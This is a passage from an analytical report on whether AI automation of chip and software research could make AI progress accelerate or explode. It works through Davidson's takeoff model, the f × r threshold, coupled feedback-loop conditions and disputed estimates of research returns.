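The equipment share is uncertain too. Davidson took it from data on research in general, where labour makes up 65% to 90% of the cost, depending on how certain items are classified. Equipment's share could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 35%. With ρ at −0.26, the limit would be about 55-fold at the highest share and more than 6,000-fold at the lowest.

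Even if research can go at most 100 times as fast, it could double FLOP/$ in ten days, assuming a doubling takes 2.7 years at the old pace. The amount of equipment also grows in the simulation, because spending on it rises with the rest of the research budget, and rises faster once AI speeds up economic growth.

The model does not include robots. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an anonymous reviewer pointed out that Davidson can represent a shortage of robots only by giving equipment a larger share of the work. Davidson agreed that laboratory technicians' manual work fits best under equipment, and wrote that a better model would automate physical labour separately.

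### Why human spending takes years to matter

In the simulation, governments and firms "wake up" to AI's economic potential when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Growth in the people and equipment used for hardware research then rises from about 4% a year to 17%.

The model assumes this jump because a developer that plans to spend $1 trillion on a training run would gain from spending another $500 billion on research that doubles FLOP/$. By comparison, the whole semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion a year on research. The simulation switches from one growth rate to the other without calculating what investors would gain, and Davidson called such assumptions about investment "hacky".

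FLOP/$ responds slowly to the new spending because it depends on all the research ever done. If the budget has long grown at 5% a year, that total equals 20 years of work at the current pace. The table shows the effect of raising budget growth from 5% to 17% a year, assuming no help from AI, no parallelisation penalty and an r of 5.2.

| Years after the change | Yearly research (start = 1) | Cumulative research (start = 1) | Growth of cumulative research per year | Doubling time of FLOP/$ |
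|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 7.0% | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.4% | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 10.5% | 1.3 years |
| 15 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 14.3% | 0.9 years |

After three years, firms spend two-thirds more on research each year, but cumulative research spending has grown by only a fifth. A parallelisation penalty makes the delay longer.

AI can overcome this delay because it multiplies yearly research by much more. If AI raised research input 64-fold, the maximum at 75% automation, one year of work would equal 64 years at the old pace. With no parallelisation penalty, cumulative research would more than quadruple in that year.

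Davidson's summary caps spending on hardware research at 1% of world output, while the full report caps it at 3%, or about $2.5 trillion a year. Starting from $70 billion and growing at 17% a year, spending would take about 15 years to reach the lower cap and 21 years to reach the higher one. Takeoff is usually over well before then, so the discrepancy should affect only the slowest runs.

### From better designs to more compute

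Davidson treated every gain in FLOP/$ as a better chip at the same price, and every rise in world spending on computation as more chips. In the model, compute gets cheaper because each chip does more. In reality, a rush to buy AI chips would also push up their price, so an actual buyer might not get the whole saving. Davidson ignored this price rise because AI progress depends on how much computation the world can do, whoever profits from selling it.

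A better design adds nothing until someone manufactures it. The simulation therefore keeps track of the world's stock of computing capacity:

**next year's stock = this year's stock + (world output × share spent on chips × FLOP/$)**

Suppose the stock of compute equals two years of production at current chip quality, and new chips suddenly become ten times as good. If factories make the same number of chips as before, next year's production adds the equivalent of ten years of production at the old quality. The stock grows sixfold, from two years' worth to twelve, although FLOP/$ has risen tenfold. A software improvement, by contrast, can run on all the existing chips at once. The model also has an optional delay between designing a chip and starting to make it.

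The simulation lowers r by the same amount for each tenfold gain in FLOP/$, so that r reaches zero at the physical limit. If r is 2 and chips can still improve a million-fold, r will be 1 after they have improved a thousand-fold. Davidson found that this decline hardly affects the results as long as the limit is at least 10^25 FLOP/$.

### What the model predicted in 2023

With Davidson's best guess for every input, takeoff lasted about 5 years. When he switched off the effects of AI automation, it lasted 14 years. The difference reflects the combined effect of automation in chip research, software research and the wider economy, so it doesn't show how much came from chip research alone.

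*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Davidson and Epoch AI, also reported 10,000 runs with inputs drawn at random from ranges that Davidson chose. Davidson and Epoch AI discarded draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. In the remaining runs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was shorter than the takeoff in the best-guess run partly because the discarded draws tended to have a large gap between the compute needed for 20% and for 100% of tasks.

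For research tasks alone, going from 20% to 100% automation took longer, at 4.3 years. AI reaches 20% automation earlier in research than in the economy as a whole, before progress has sped up much.

The table shows how hardware progress changed in the runs, giving median doubling times at various points before AI could readily do all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full automation | FLOP/$ | Software | World output |
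|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Nearly all of the acceleration in the last two rows for FLOP/$ must come from AI researchers. At an r of 5.2, a doubling time of 0.3 years requires cumulative research to grow at 44% a year. In the earlier calculation without AI, cumulative research is still growing at only 14% a year fifteen years after the change in spending. However, the table doesn't describe any single simulated future, because the medians for different quantities and dates come from different runs.

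These figures rest on Cotra's estimates of training requirements, which gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31, the date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. Davidson adjusted the model's output to allow for deployment delays and possible sudden jumps in capability. He kept a median of 3 years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years.

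### Why hardware returns matter less than one might expect

To find out which inputs mattered most, Davidson moved each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. He ranked seven as the most important for the speed of takeoff:

1. the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% of tasks
3. the parallelisation penalty
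4. returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold research back
7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer

Returns to hardware research are not on the list, which is surprising because FLOP/$ in the model doubles about five times for every doubling of cumulative research. The main reason is probably that cumulative hardware research grows slowly. Without AI, it grows by about 40% in the five years after wake-up. That growth multiplies FLOP/$ by 5.6 if r is 5.2, and by 2.4 if r is half that. The difference is less than half an order of magnitude, in a takeoff that has to cover four. At the average speed Davidson calculated for human investment alone, covering that difference would take about nine months.

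Davidson expected cumulative software research to grow at 25% a year, faster than cumulative chip research, so the same returns would improve software more quickly. His estimate of software returns was much less certain, ranging from 0.8 to 5, because he had better historical data for chips than for algorithms. Over five years of 25% growth, the lowest value multiplies software efficiency by less than 3 and the highest by about 500. Better software also takes effect immediately, while better chips are added to a stock of older ones.

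Chip research could still matter a lot, because the ranking measures how much uncertainty about each input affects the answer, and an input can be important without being very uncertain. Three of the seven inputs also affect chip research directly: the parallelisation penalty, the ease of automating research and the drag from human tasks. If AI turned out to be much worse at chip design than Davidson assumed, that would show up under the fifth item, whatever the value of hardware returns.

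Epoch AI called the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis", and the reviewer objected that changing one input at a time hides how inputs interact. This is especially relevant to chips because hardware returns should matter more when software returns are poor and progress depends more on chips. When software returns are good, rapid software progress may complete takeoff before hardware has time to contribute much. A test that keeps software returns at their central value can't detect this interaction, but varying inputs in pairs, as the reviewer requested, would.

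### Disputed assumptions

The reviewer doubted that gains from hardware and software simply multiply, based on a comparison of two neural network designs: transformers, which underlie today's language models, and the older LSTM. Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute increases, so their advantage is larger on better hardware. If the measured trend is extended from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, the gain from switching to transformers becomes about 150 times larger than a fixed multiplier would give. If other software advances behave the same way, Davidson's equation underestimates the value of better chips. However, this estimate extrapolates a single comparison across twelve orders of magnitude.

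A more basic difficulty is the delay between inventing something and using it. The reviewer pointed out that progress can't accelerate without limit unless these delays shrink towards zero. The simulation has no explicit delay in putting AI to work. Davidson accepted that this omission makes takeoff too fast, which is one reason he expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than the model predicts. He thought the delays would be short in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and have no wary customers to persuade. Those are reasonable grounds for expecting firms to adopt AI quickly, but neither shortens the time a factory needs to make and test a chip.

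The parallelisation penalty may be too mild, because rival companies and governments often pursue the same advance in secret, and a boom attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones. In the public version of the model, changing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years at the best-guess settings. But duplication and poor investment are common in other fields of research too, so the historical data already include some of their effect. Changing λ while holding β fixed also exaggerates the delay. Since r = λ/β, this change cuts r to a seventh of its value, which for chips is less than 1 and far below what the past fifty years suggest.

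The reviewer also wanted the model tested against real data, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the following decade. The unexpectedly fast growth of FLOP/$ since 2023 provides a partial test. The investment boom may explain this growth, in which case the model's equations could be right but its timing of wake-up wrong. Checking this would require rerunning the simulation with actual research spending since 2023.

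## Could automated chip research alone keep AI progress accelerating?

According to the models' equations, chip progress would keep accelerating on its own once AI did about a fifth of the research, if r stayed near its historical value of 5. Forethought is less confident about real chips, and puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 65% even if AI did all the cognitive work.

### Holding everything else still

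Testing the chip loop by itself requires holding every other source of progress fixed. In this scenario, AI developers stop improving their software, buyers spend the same inflation-adjusted amount on chips every year, and factories make the same number of them. The number of human researchers and the amount of laboratory equipment also stay constant. AI becomes better or more plentiful only because each chip does more.

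This is only a thought experiment, but it is useful because chip progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to the loop, such as faster growth in human spending on research. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour.

Assuming a fixed budget also leaves out what Davidson and colleagues call the economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. If the feedback loop from automated chip research accelerates on a fixed budget, it would accelerate more easily on a growing one.

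With software and spending fixed, effective compute grows at the same rate as FLOP/$, so if growth in one accelerates, growth in the other does too. Whether AI's abilities also accelerate depends partly on how they are measured. Forethought treats a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump in ability, the size of the jump between OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. If that relationship held, accelerating growth in FLOP/$ would make such jumps more and more frequent.

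### The f × r test

Jones's equation says that chip quality, *Q*, grows at a rate proportional to *L*^λ ÷ *Q*^β, where *L* is research effort. Suppose AI does a share f of the research. In the simplest version of the models, research effort is then:

**_L_ = (human and equipment input)^(1 − f) × (AI labour)^f**

The human and equipment input is constant here. The number of chips and the software are constant too, so AI labour doubles whenever chip quality doubles. Research effort is therefore proportional to *Q*^f. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

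**growth rate of *Q* = constant × *Q*^(fλ − β)**

**improvement in *Q* per year = constant × *Q*^(1 + fλ − β)**

A 1% improvement in chips provides enough extra AI labour to raise the pace of progress by fλ%. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers the pace by β%. Progress accelerates if fλ is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, that condition is the same as:

**f × r > 1**

With full automation, f is 1, so the exponent on *Q* in the second equation becomes 1 + λ − β. Ord derives the same expression for AI that supplies all the research labour.

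Cunningham and colleagues reach the same kind of condition by adding up the routes through which a technology affects its own improvement. For chips, take λ = 1 and β = 0.2. If research effort stays the same, a 1% improvement in chips raises the next year's absolute gain by 0.8%. Even steady percentage growth needs 1%, which is why the chip industry has had to keep expanding its research. The route through AI labour adds f, the automated share of chip research, to the 0.8, so a chip loop on its own passes the threshold of 1 when more than 20% of the research is automated.

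The threshold depends heavily on r. The table assumes no parallelisation penalty, and its last two columns assume full automation.

| r | Share of research AI must exceed | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | Total time for all doublings, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 57% | 2.35 times |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 3.4 times |
| 1.25 | 80% | 87% | 7.7 times |
| 1 | Even 100% gives only steady growth | 100% | No limit |
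| 0.5 | No share is enough | 200% | No limit |

The condition helps to explain why computers have not already set off an explosion in chip quality, even though, as Chan and colleagues point out, better chips have long powered better chip design tools. They suggest that a feedback loop in AI software may differ from these earlier loops in how much of the work AI does, and the same reasoning applies to chips. A tool that does a few per cent of the research offsets diminishing returns only slightly, and people still have to supply the rest of the growth in research effort.

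The share f refers to all research work, including work that only equipment can do. In Davidson's simplified formula from 2023, equipment accounts for 30%, so f can't exceed 70%. AI would therefore have to do 29% of the thinking to reach the 20% threshold at r = 5, and 71% of the thinking at r = 2. If r were below 1.43, even AI that did all of the thinking would fall short.

One assumption in the formula for *L* favours acceleration: that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human work indefinitely. If the tasks left to humans instead limit overall progress, 20% automation might start an acceleration, but f would have to keep rising to sustain it.

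The test may also be too strict, because it assumes that doubling computation only doubles AI labour, as if developers ran twice as many copies of the same system. Ord calls models of this kind a "labour explosion" and something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Even with frozen software, developers could use better chips for larger training runs. If each doubling of computation increased AI's research labour 2.8-fold instead of twofold, the threshold at r = 5 would fall from 20% to about 13%.

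### Doublings that get shorter

If AI does all chip research, λ is 1, and r is 5, then β is 0.2 and the growth rate of chip quality is proportional to *Q*^0.8. Each time chip quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the next doubling takes 57% as long as the last.

If the first doubling of chip quality takes 21 months, about the recent pace for AI chips, the second takes 12 months, the third 7, the fourth 4 and the fifth a little over 2. Infinitely many doublings take a total of about 49 months, 2.35 times as long as the first, so chip quality in the equation becomes infinite at that point.

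Diminishing returns on the scale seen in the chip industry do little to prevent this. Ord retells a simpler version of Solomonoff's argument in which ideas never get harder to find, so every doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole series takes four years, twice as long as the first doubling. Raising β from zero to 0.2 lengthens the series to only 2.35 times the first doubling.

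Moravec found that such a loop can produce an explosion even if computing speed doesn't grow exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, and faster machines design their successors proportionally faster. The design times are then 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Chips that improved by a fixed amount each generation would therefore narrowly fail to produce an explosion.

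The value of r determines whether the doublings get shorter, and the individual values of λ and β determine by how much. With Davidson's best guess of λ = 2/3, an r of 5 implies a β of about 0.13. Each doubling then takes 69% as long as the last, and the whole series takes 3.2 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 2.35 times.

Doubling times have shrunk at comparable rates before, though in a very different setting. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes estimates of the doubling time of world output, which more than halved at each step from 223 years in 1820 to 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. It was still 31 years in 1940 and 19 in 2019, so a rapid acceleration can stop long before growth becomes infinite.

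### Why real chips can't follow the equation to the end

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI will literally reach infinity. Physical limits rule this out for chips, but the equation probably stops holding before chips reach those limits, because in it, AI benefits from each improvement as soon as someone finds it. Chip makers have to bring a new technology into their factories and then produce enough new chips to matter. Forethought estimates that this takes many months, so factories couldn't keep up with a doubling every two months, as in the example.

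Ord calls the time to go once around a feedback loop its "generation time". A loop that makes a finite improvement each time needs infinitely many rounds to reach infinity, so it can get there by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If making and installing a new chip always takes some minimum time, the generation time can't shrink that far, however large the improvement from each generation.

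A minimum generation time doesn't necessarily stop progress from accelerating, though, because each generation can be a bigger improvement than the last. Suppose AI's chips are all replaced once a year, and AI spends each year doing research with the chips it has. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2 as before, suppose the first year's research makes chips twice as good. The second year's research then improves them 3.2-fold and the third year's 12-fold, so after three years chips are 77 times as good as at the start. If there were no delay and the first doubling took one year, chip quality in the equation would become infinite after 2.35 years.

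In the fourth year of this example, chips would improve about 6,700-fold, bringing the total gain to roughly 500,000-fold. Forethought estimates that chip technology can improve about a million-fold before it approaches a physical limit on energy efficiency, so only about one more doubling would remain. The example also assumes that a vastly larger research effort would not suffer from crowding, which makes the later gains especially doubtful.

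Ord thinks a gentler course is plausible. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, each generation might improve the technology by a constant percentage. Progress would then be exponential, at a much faster rate than people could achieve, before levelling off near the limit.

A technology's growth rate can keep rising without its growth being explosive in the strict sense, which means becoming infinite in a finite time. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in that way, it would eventually outgrow any exponential without ever becoming infinite. A forecast that AI progress will accelerate is therefore much weaker than a forecast of strictly explosive growth.

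### Where Forethought's 65% comes from

Forethought's estimate is the probability that, once AI has automated all the cognitive work in chip research, doubling the input to the loop would more than double its output. In that case, each doubling would come faster than the last. The estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, which Forethought says would lower the probability.

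Forethought starts from the historical r of about 5 and lowers it because AI would increase only the cognitive inputs and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. It thinks the adjusted r is still more likely than not to exceed 1, but doesn't give a number for either adjustment.

Davidson's 2023 assumptions allow a rough calculation of the effect of counting only cognitive work. If cognitive work is 70% of research and equipment is 30%, doubling only the cognitive work multiplies total research input by 1.62. At an r of 5, FLOP/$ then doubles 3.5 times instead of five. Davidson's sources allow an equipment share of anywhere from 10% to 35%, which gives 4.5 doublings at the low end and 3.25 at the high end. Counting only cognitive work therefore modestly reduces the safety margin.

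The size of the second adjustment depends on how much further chips can improve. Forethought estimates two orders of magnitude within the current approach to making chips and about six in total. Suppose the cognitive-only figure starts at 3.5 and falls by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at the limit, as in the Full Takeoff Model. If chips can improve by six orders of magnitude, the figure falls below 1 once they have improved about 20,000-fold. If AI never gets beyond the current approach, it falls below 1 after about a 27-fold improvement.

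On these assumptions, chip progress accelerates at first in both cases, but the amount of progress made before the acceleration ends differs greatly. The 65% estimate therefore seems cautious if it refers only to initial acceleration. It is easier to defend as the probability that acceleration would last long enough to transform AI, because that would probably require new kinds of chips, and the historical data come mostly from improvements to one kind.

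For comparison, Forethought gives software progress on its own about a 50% chance of accelerating. Its central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the break-even point lies well inside the range. Chips start much further above break-even, but their feedback loop relies more on physical equipment.

### How far r could fall

With equipment at 30% of research, the chip loop needs an r above 1.43. Several possible corrections to the historical figure push r toward that threshold. The table applies them in turn, starting from either Davidson's estimate for 2008–2018 or the value of about 2 based on NVIDIA's research budget alone. The second value is probably too low.

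| Correction | Starting from 2008–2018 | Starting from NVIDIA's budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| A fifth of past progress came from production experience | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| AI increases only the cognitive 70% of inputs | 2.4 | 1.1 |

In the first column, the figure stays well above 1 after both corrections, so the loop still accelerates. A further correction, such as one for ideas that chip makers borrowed from other fields, would have to cut the figure by more than half to change that. In the second column, the figure is barely above 1. It would drop below 1 after only a fourfold improvement as chips approached their limits, even if they started with six orders of magnitude of room to improve.

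No single correction overturns the conclusion, but several pessimistic ones together could. The production correction is a guess, but it belongs in this test because factories that make the same number of chips every year gain experience more slowly than a growing industry.

Crowding might weaken the loop more than any of these corrections, because full automation could multiply research effort many times over within a few years. With AI doing all the thinking, equipment fixed at 30% and β still at 0.2, the loop would stop accelerating if this sudden growth pushed λ below about 0.29. At that value, doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by only 22%. That would be severe crowding, but no industry has expanded its research fast enough to show whether it would happen.

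### A speed-up, an acceleration and a high speed

The statement that AI will speed up chip progress can mean that AI will raise the pace once, that it will make the pace keep rising, or that it will make chips improve a great deal within a few years. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

Progress can speed up once without any feedback. Forethought expects such a speedup whenever AI automates one of the loops, but progress may slow down again if the loop is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a speedup can also end when AI improves only one of two necessary parts of a system. For example, if a chip spends half its time on arithmetic and half on moving data, speeding up only the arithmetic can make the chip at most twice as fast.

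A fading speed-up can still be large. Suppose r is 0.8, so the loop fails the f × r test and can't sustain acceleration even with full automation, but AI immediately multiplies research effort by ten. The first doubling takes about 2 months instead of 21, and each later one takes 19% longer than the one before. By the time progress has slowed to its old pace, chips are 10,000 times as good. Ignoring manufacturing delays, that takes just over eight years, compared with 23 years at a constant 21 months per doubling.

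Conversely, a loop can pass the test and still make little difference for a long time. Suppose AI does 30% of chip research, r is 5 and λ is 1. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes 21 months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about 13 years, compared with 17.5 years at a constant pace. For the first few years, the acceleration would be hard to detect.

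## What happens when the chip and software loops run together?

Each loop needs less automation to produce explosive growth when the other is also running, because better chips and better software each add AI researchers to both kinds of research. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, published as a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, AI would have to do about 100% of software research for the software loop alone to produce explosive growth. If AI did equal shares of software and chip research, 17% of each would be enough.

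### Two technologies that improve each other

The paper describes research as a network of sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The simplest version has two sectors. Write *S* for the efficiency of AI software and *H* for chip quality in FLOP/$ (the *Q* of the equations for chips alone). Then:

**growth rate of *S* = constant × *H*^φ_S ÷ *S*^β_S**

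**growth rate of *H* = constant × *S*^φ_H ÷ *H*^β_H**

The two βs are the diminishing returns in each sector. The two φs are spillovers: when chips get 1% better, software progress speeds up by φ_S%, and when software gets 1% better, chip progress speeds up by φ_H%. Growth is explosive if the spillovers multiply to more than the diminishing returns do:

**β_S × β_H < φ_S × φ_H**

To see why, suppose software grows at rate *s* and chip quality at rate *h*. Software progress speeds up if φ_S × *h* is larger than β_S × *s*. Chip progress speeds up if φ_H × *s* is larger than β_H × *h*. Multiplying the two inequalities cancels *s* and *h* and leaves the condition above.

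If β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, the diminishing returns multiply to 0.2. If both spillovers are 0.5, they multiply to 0.25, which is larger, so growth is explosive. Both technologies keep accelerating as long as chips improve between 2 and 2.5 times as fast as software, and the ratio settles into that range on its own. Chips' mild diminishing returns make up for the much steeper ones in software.

AI researchers are one source of such spillovers. On a fixed number of chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to *S* × *H*, since doubling either one lets developers run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does a share f_S of software research, a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software progress by f_S × λ_S%. A 1% improvement in software has the same effect, which cancels part of software's own diminishing returns. The same is true of chip research, so the condition becomes:

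**(β_S − f_S λ_S) × (β_H − f_H λ_H) < f_S λ_S × f_H λ_H**

Multiplying this out and dividing by β_S × β_H reduces it to a sum:

**f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1**

The terms for the two loops therefore add together. Either loop is explosive by itself if its term is above 1. Suppose r_S is 1 and r_H is 5, and AI does half of software research and 15% of chip research. The software term is 0.5 and the chip term is 0.75, so each loop would fade if it ran alone. Their sum is 1.25, so growth is explosive when they run together.

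### Adding the rest of the economy

The full model also includes the production of goods and services, which pays for chips, and general research, which raises productivity across the economy. Its condition for explosive growth has four terms:

**f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A ÷ (1 − α) > 1**

As before, f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI performs, and r is the sector's returns to research. The letters after them stand for the sectors: *Y* for goods and services, *S* for software research, *H* for hardware research and *A* for general research. The symbol α is the share of income that goes to owners of buildings and machines, so 1 − α is the share that goes to labour.

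Each term measures how much one doubling of effective compute contributes to the next:

- **Software research (f_S r_S).** AI labour doubles, which raises research input by f_S doublings. That produces f_S × r_S doublings of software efficiency.
- **Hardware research (f_H r_H).** In the same way, chip quality doubles f_H × r_H times.
- **Goods and services (f_Y).** More AI labour raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more machines, which raise it further. Output eventually doubles f_Y times, and so does the number of chips the economy can buy.
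- **General research (f_A r_A ÷ (1 − α)).** Productivity doubles f_A × r_A times. Investment in machines then magnifies the effect on output, by 1.67 if labour's share is 0.6.

If the total is more than one doubling, each round produces more than it started with. Davidson and colleagues call the route through research the technological feedback loop and the route through output the economic feedback loop.

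The model covers more than the software and chip technology loops because it also lets the number of chips grow with spending. Its third term represents the chip technology loop, and its first and fourth terms represent effects that come from buying more chips. A full-stack explosion in Forethought's sense would involve all four terms.

### How much automation does it take?

The paper sets r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share of income at 0.6. The values for chips and general research come from Bloom and colleagues. With these numbers, the condition becomes:

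**f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1**

If AI does the same share of the work in several sectors, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of their coefficients.

| Where AI does an equal share of the work | Sum of coefficients | Share AI must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| All four sectors | 7.53 | 13% |

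Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the total in the bottom row. One percentage point of automation in chip research counts as much as five points in software research or goods production, or more than nine in general research. On these numbers, someone watching for explosive growth should pay close attention to the share of chip research that AI does, even though chip research is a small industry.

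The first row is a borderline case, since a slightly higher r_S would make software progress explosive by itself and a slightly lower one would make it fade. The thresholds that include chips are less sensitive to r_S but depend heavily on r_H. If r_H were 2, the lowest estimate based on NVIDIA's research budget, the threshold for software and chips together would rise from 17% to 33%.

Equipment also matters. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) treats research as the work of people and AI, without laboratories or test wafers. If equipment accounts for 30% of hardware research, as in Davidson's 2023 model, and the amount of equipment stays fixed, the chip coefficient falls from 5 to 3.5. AI would then have to do 22% of the thinking in both sectors instead of 17%.

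Like the test for chips alone, all these thresholds assume that AI labour can make up for scarce human work indefinitely. The 2026 paper also examines bottlenecks and finds that they prevent explosive growth unless automation keeps advancing quickly enough.

The 2025 presentation ends with a good objection to the whole approach, which is that automating agriculture apparently wasn't enough for a growth explosion, even though tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who built better tractors. One answer is that perhaps it was enough, since the condition shows only whether an economy is on course for an explosion. Another is that diminishing returns are much milder in software and hardware than in the rest of the economy. An r of 0.32 means that general research has to double about three times to double productivity once, so a loop through farming and general technology loses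 most of its strength on each round.

### The simulated dates

A sum above 1 means the equations reach infinity at some date, which economists call a singularity. To find the date, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation that starts from recent trends in AI progress.

| Automation in the simulation | Sum of the four terms | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | About 6 years |
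| 20% of every sector | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| 15% of every sector | 1.13 | About 16 years |

The first scenario arrives soonest, even though its sum is smaller than the second's. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start. Software probably explains the difference, because it already improves quickly and full automation boosts it the most.

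In that first scenario, full automation of software contributes exactly 1, the break-even value. The remaining 0.33 makes growth explosive, and 0.25 of it comes from AI doing just 5% of chip research.

The dates should carry less weight than the thresholds because each simulation holds the automated shares fixed, whereas in reality they would rise over time, and because the 5% is an illustrative value, not a measured one. The form of the equations also matters. Ord shows that when a technology's growth depends on a power of its own level, as it does here, any growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a definite date. Some other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth that remains finite at every date.

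Davidson and colleagues listed other omissions in their 2025 presentation. Their model did not explain why firms automate when they do, or how firms and investors divide resources among sectors. It also left out competition among firms, learning from production experience, the extra cost of expanding quickly and the time it takes to build things. They also listed the quality of the parameter estimates as a limitation. Most of these omissions make the simulated dates too early, but leaving out learning from production could make them too late.

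### The dispute over software returns

Estimates of r_S vary much more than estimates of r_H, mainly because nobody has good long-run data on software progress or the effort behind it. The usual method is to measure how quickly one kind of algorithm's need for computation has fallen and compare that with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects Epoch AI's results for five fields. The last two columns of the table show the result of putting each estimate into the condition for software and chips together, with r_H set to 5.

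| Field | r_S | Chip research AI must also do if it does all software research | Equal share AI must exceed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 4% | 17% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | None | 16% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | None | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | None | 15% |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | None | 12% |

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, and satisfiability solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Both are further from today's AI than image recognition is, but the data on image recognition are noisy. Epoch AI's range for that field is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a software explosion or a software loop that dies away.

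In 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated r_S from two values, 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software, and rounded the result to 1. Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r_S stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation.

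The table suggests that this dispute, though very important for software alone, matters surprisingly little when the two loops run together. Between the lowest and highest estimates, the share that AI must exceed in both loops falls only from 17% to 12%. Better evidence on r_H would therefore be more useful than better evidence on r_S to a forecaster who expects AI to automate both kinds of research.

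r_S could also be well below every value in the table. Software researchers need computation for their experiments, but the usual estimates count only the researchers. When the number of researchers and the amount of computation have both been growing, these estimates credit the researchers with progress that extra computation made possible.

A summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts growth in research computation, research staff and software efficiency at AI companies in the ratio 1.3 to 0.85 to 1.1. If computation makes up two-thirds of research input, total input grows slightly faster than software improves, so r, the return on research input, is a little under 1. When the stock of chips is fixed, AI can expand only the remaining third, which is labour. The effective return then falls to about 0.3, and the software loop fades quickly.

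How tightly computation limits progress depends on how experiments change as AI improves. The 2025 presentation points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers may be able to run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Software progress would then ease the shortage of computation. But if experiments are informative only near the scale of the largest AI systems, and those systems keep growing, each useful experiment will need more and more computation.

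Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computation. They fitted two versions of an equation for research output to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which is a small sample for such a question. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether they must.

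A shortage of computation for experiments makes chip research more valuable, because better chips directly relieve it. Suppose AI does all the labour in software research, computation has a two-thirds weight among the research inputs, and the number of chips is fixed. With r_S at 0.3, simply adding the two loops suggests that AI would have to do about 14% of chip research for explosive growth. This sum leaves out the extra experiments that better chips allow, and including them lowers the requirement to about 8%.

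The choice of what to measure adds more uncertainty. Most estimates track efficiency, meaning how little computation a system needs to do a given task, but much of the value of recent AI comes from doing things that earlier systems could not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives efficiency and capability separate returns and finds that a software explosion requires both to be above 1, with the smaller setting the pace. In that model, a high r for efficiency alone does not establish that a software explosion is possible.

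### GATE: an investor with foresight

Epoch AI's *GATE* also includes both kinds of research, but money drives them. With its default values, the equation for chips is:

**growth rate of FLOP/$ = 0.19 × (yearly research spending)^0.14 ÷ (FLOP/$)^0.077 × room left**

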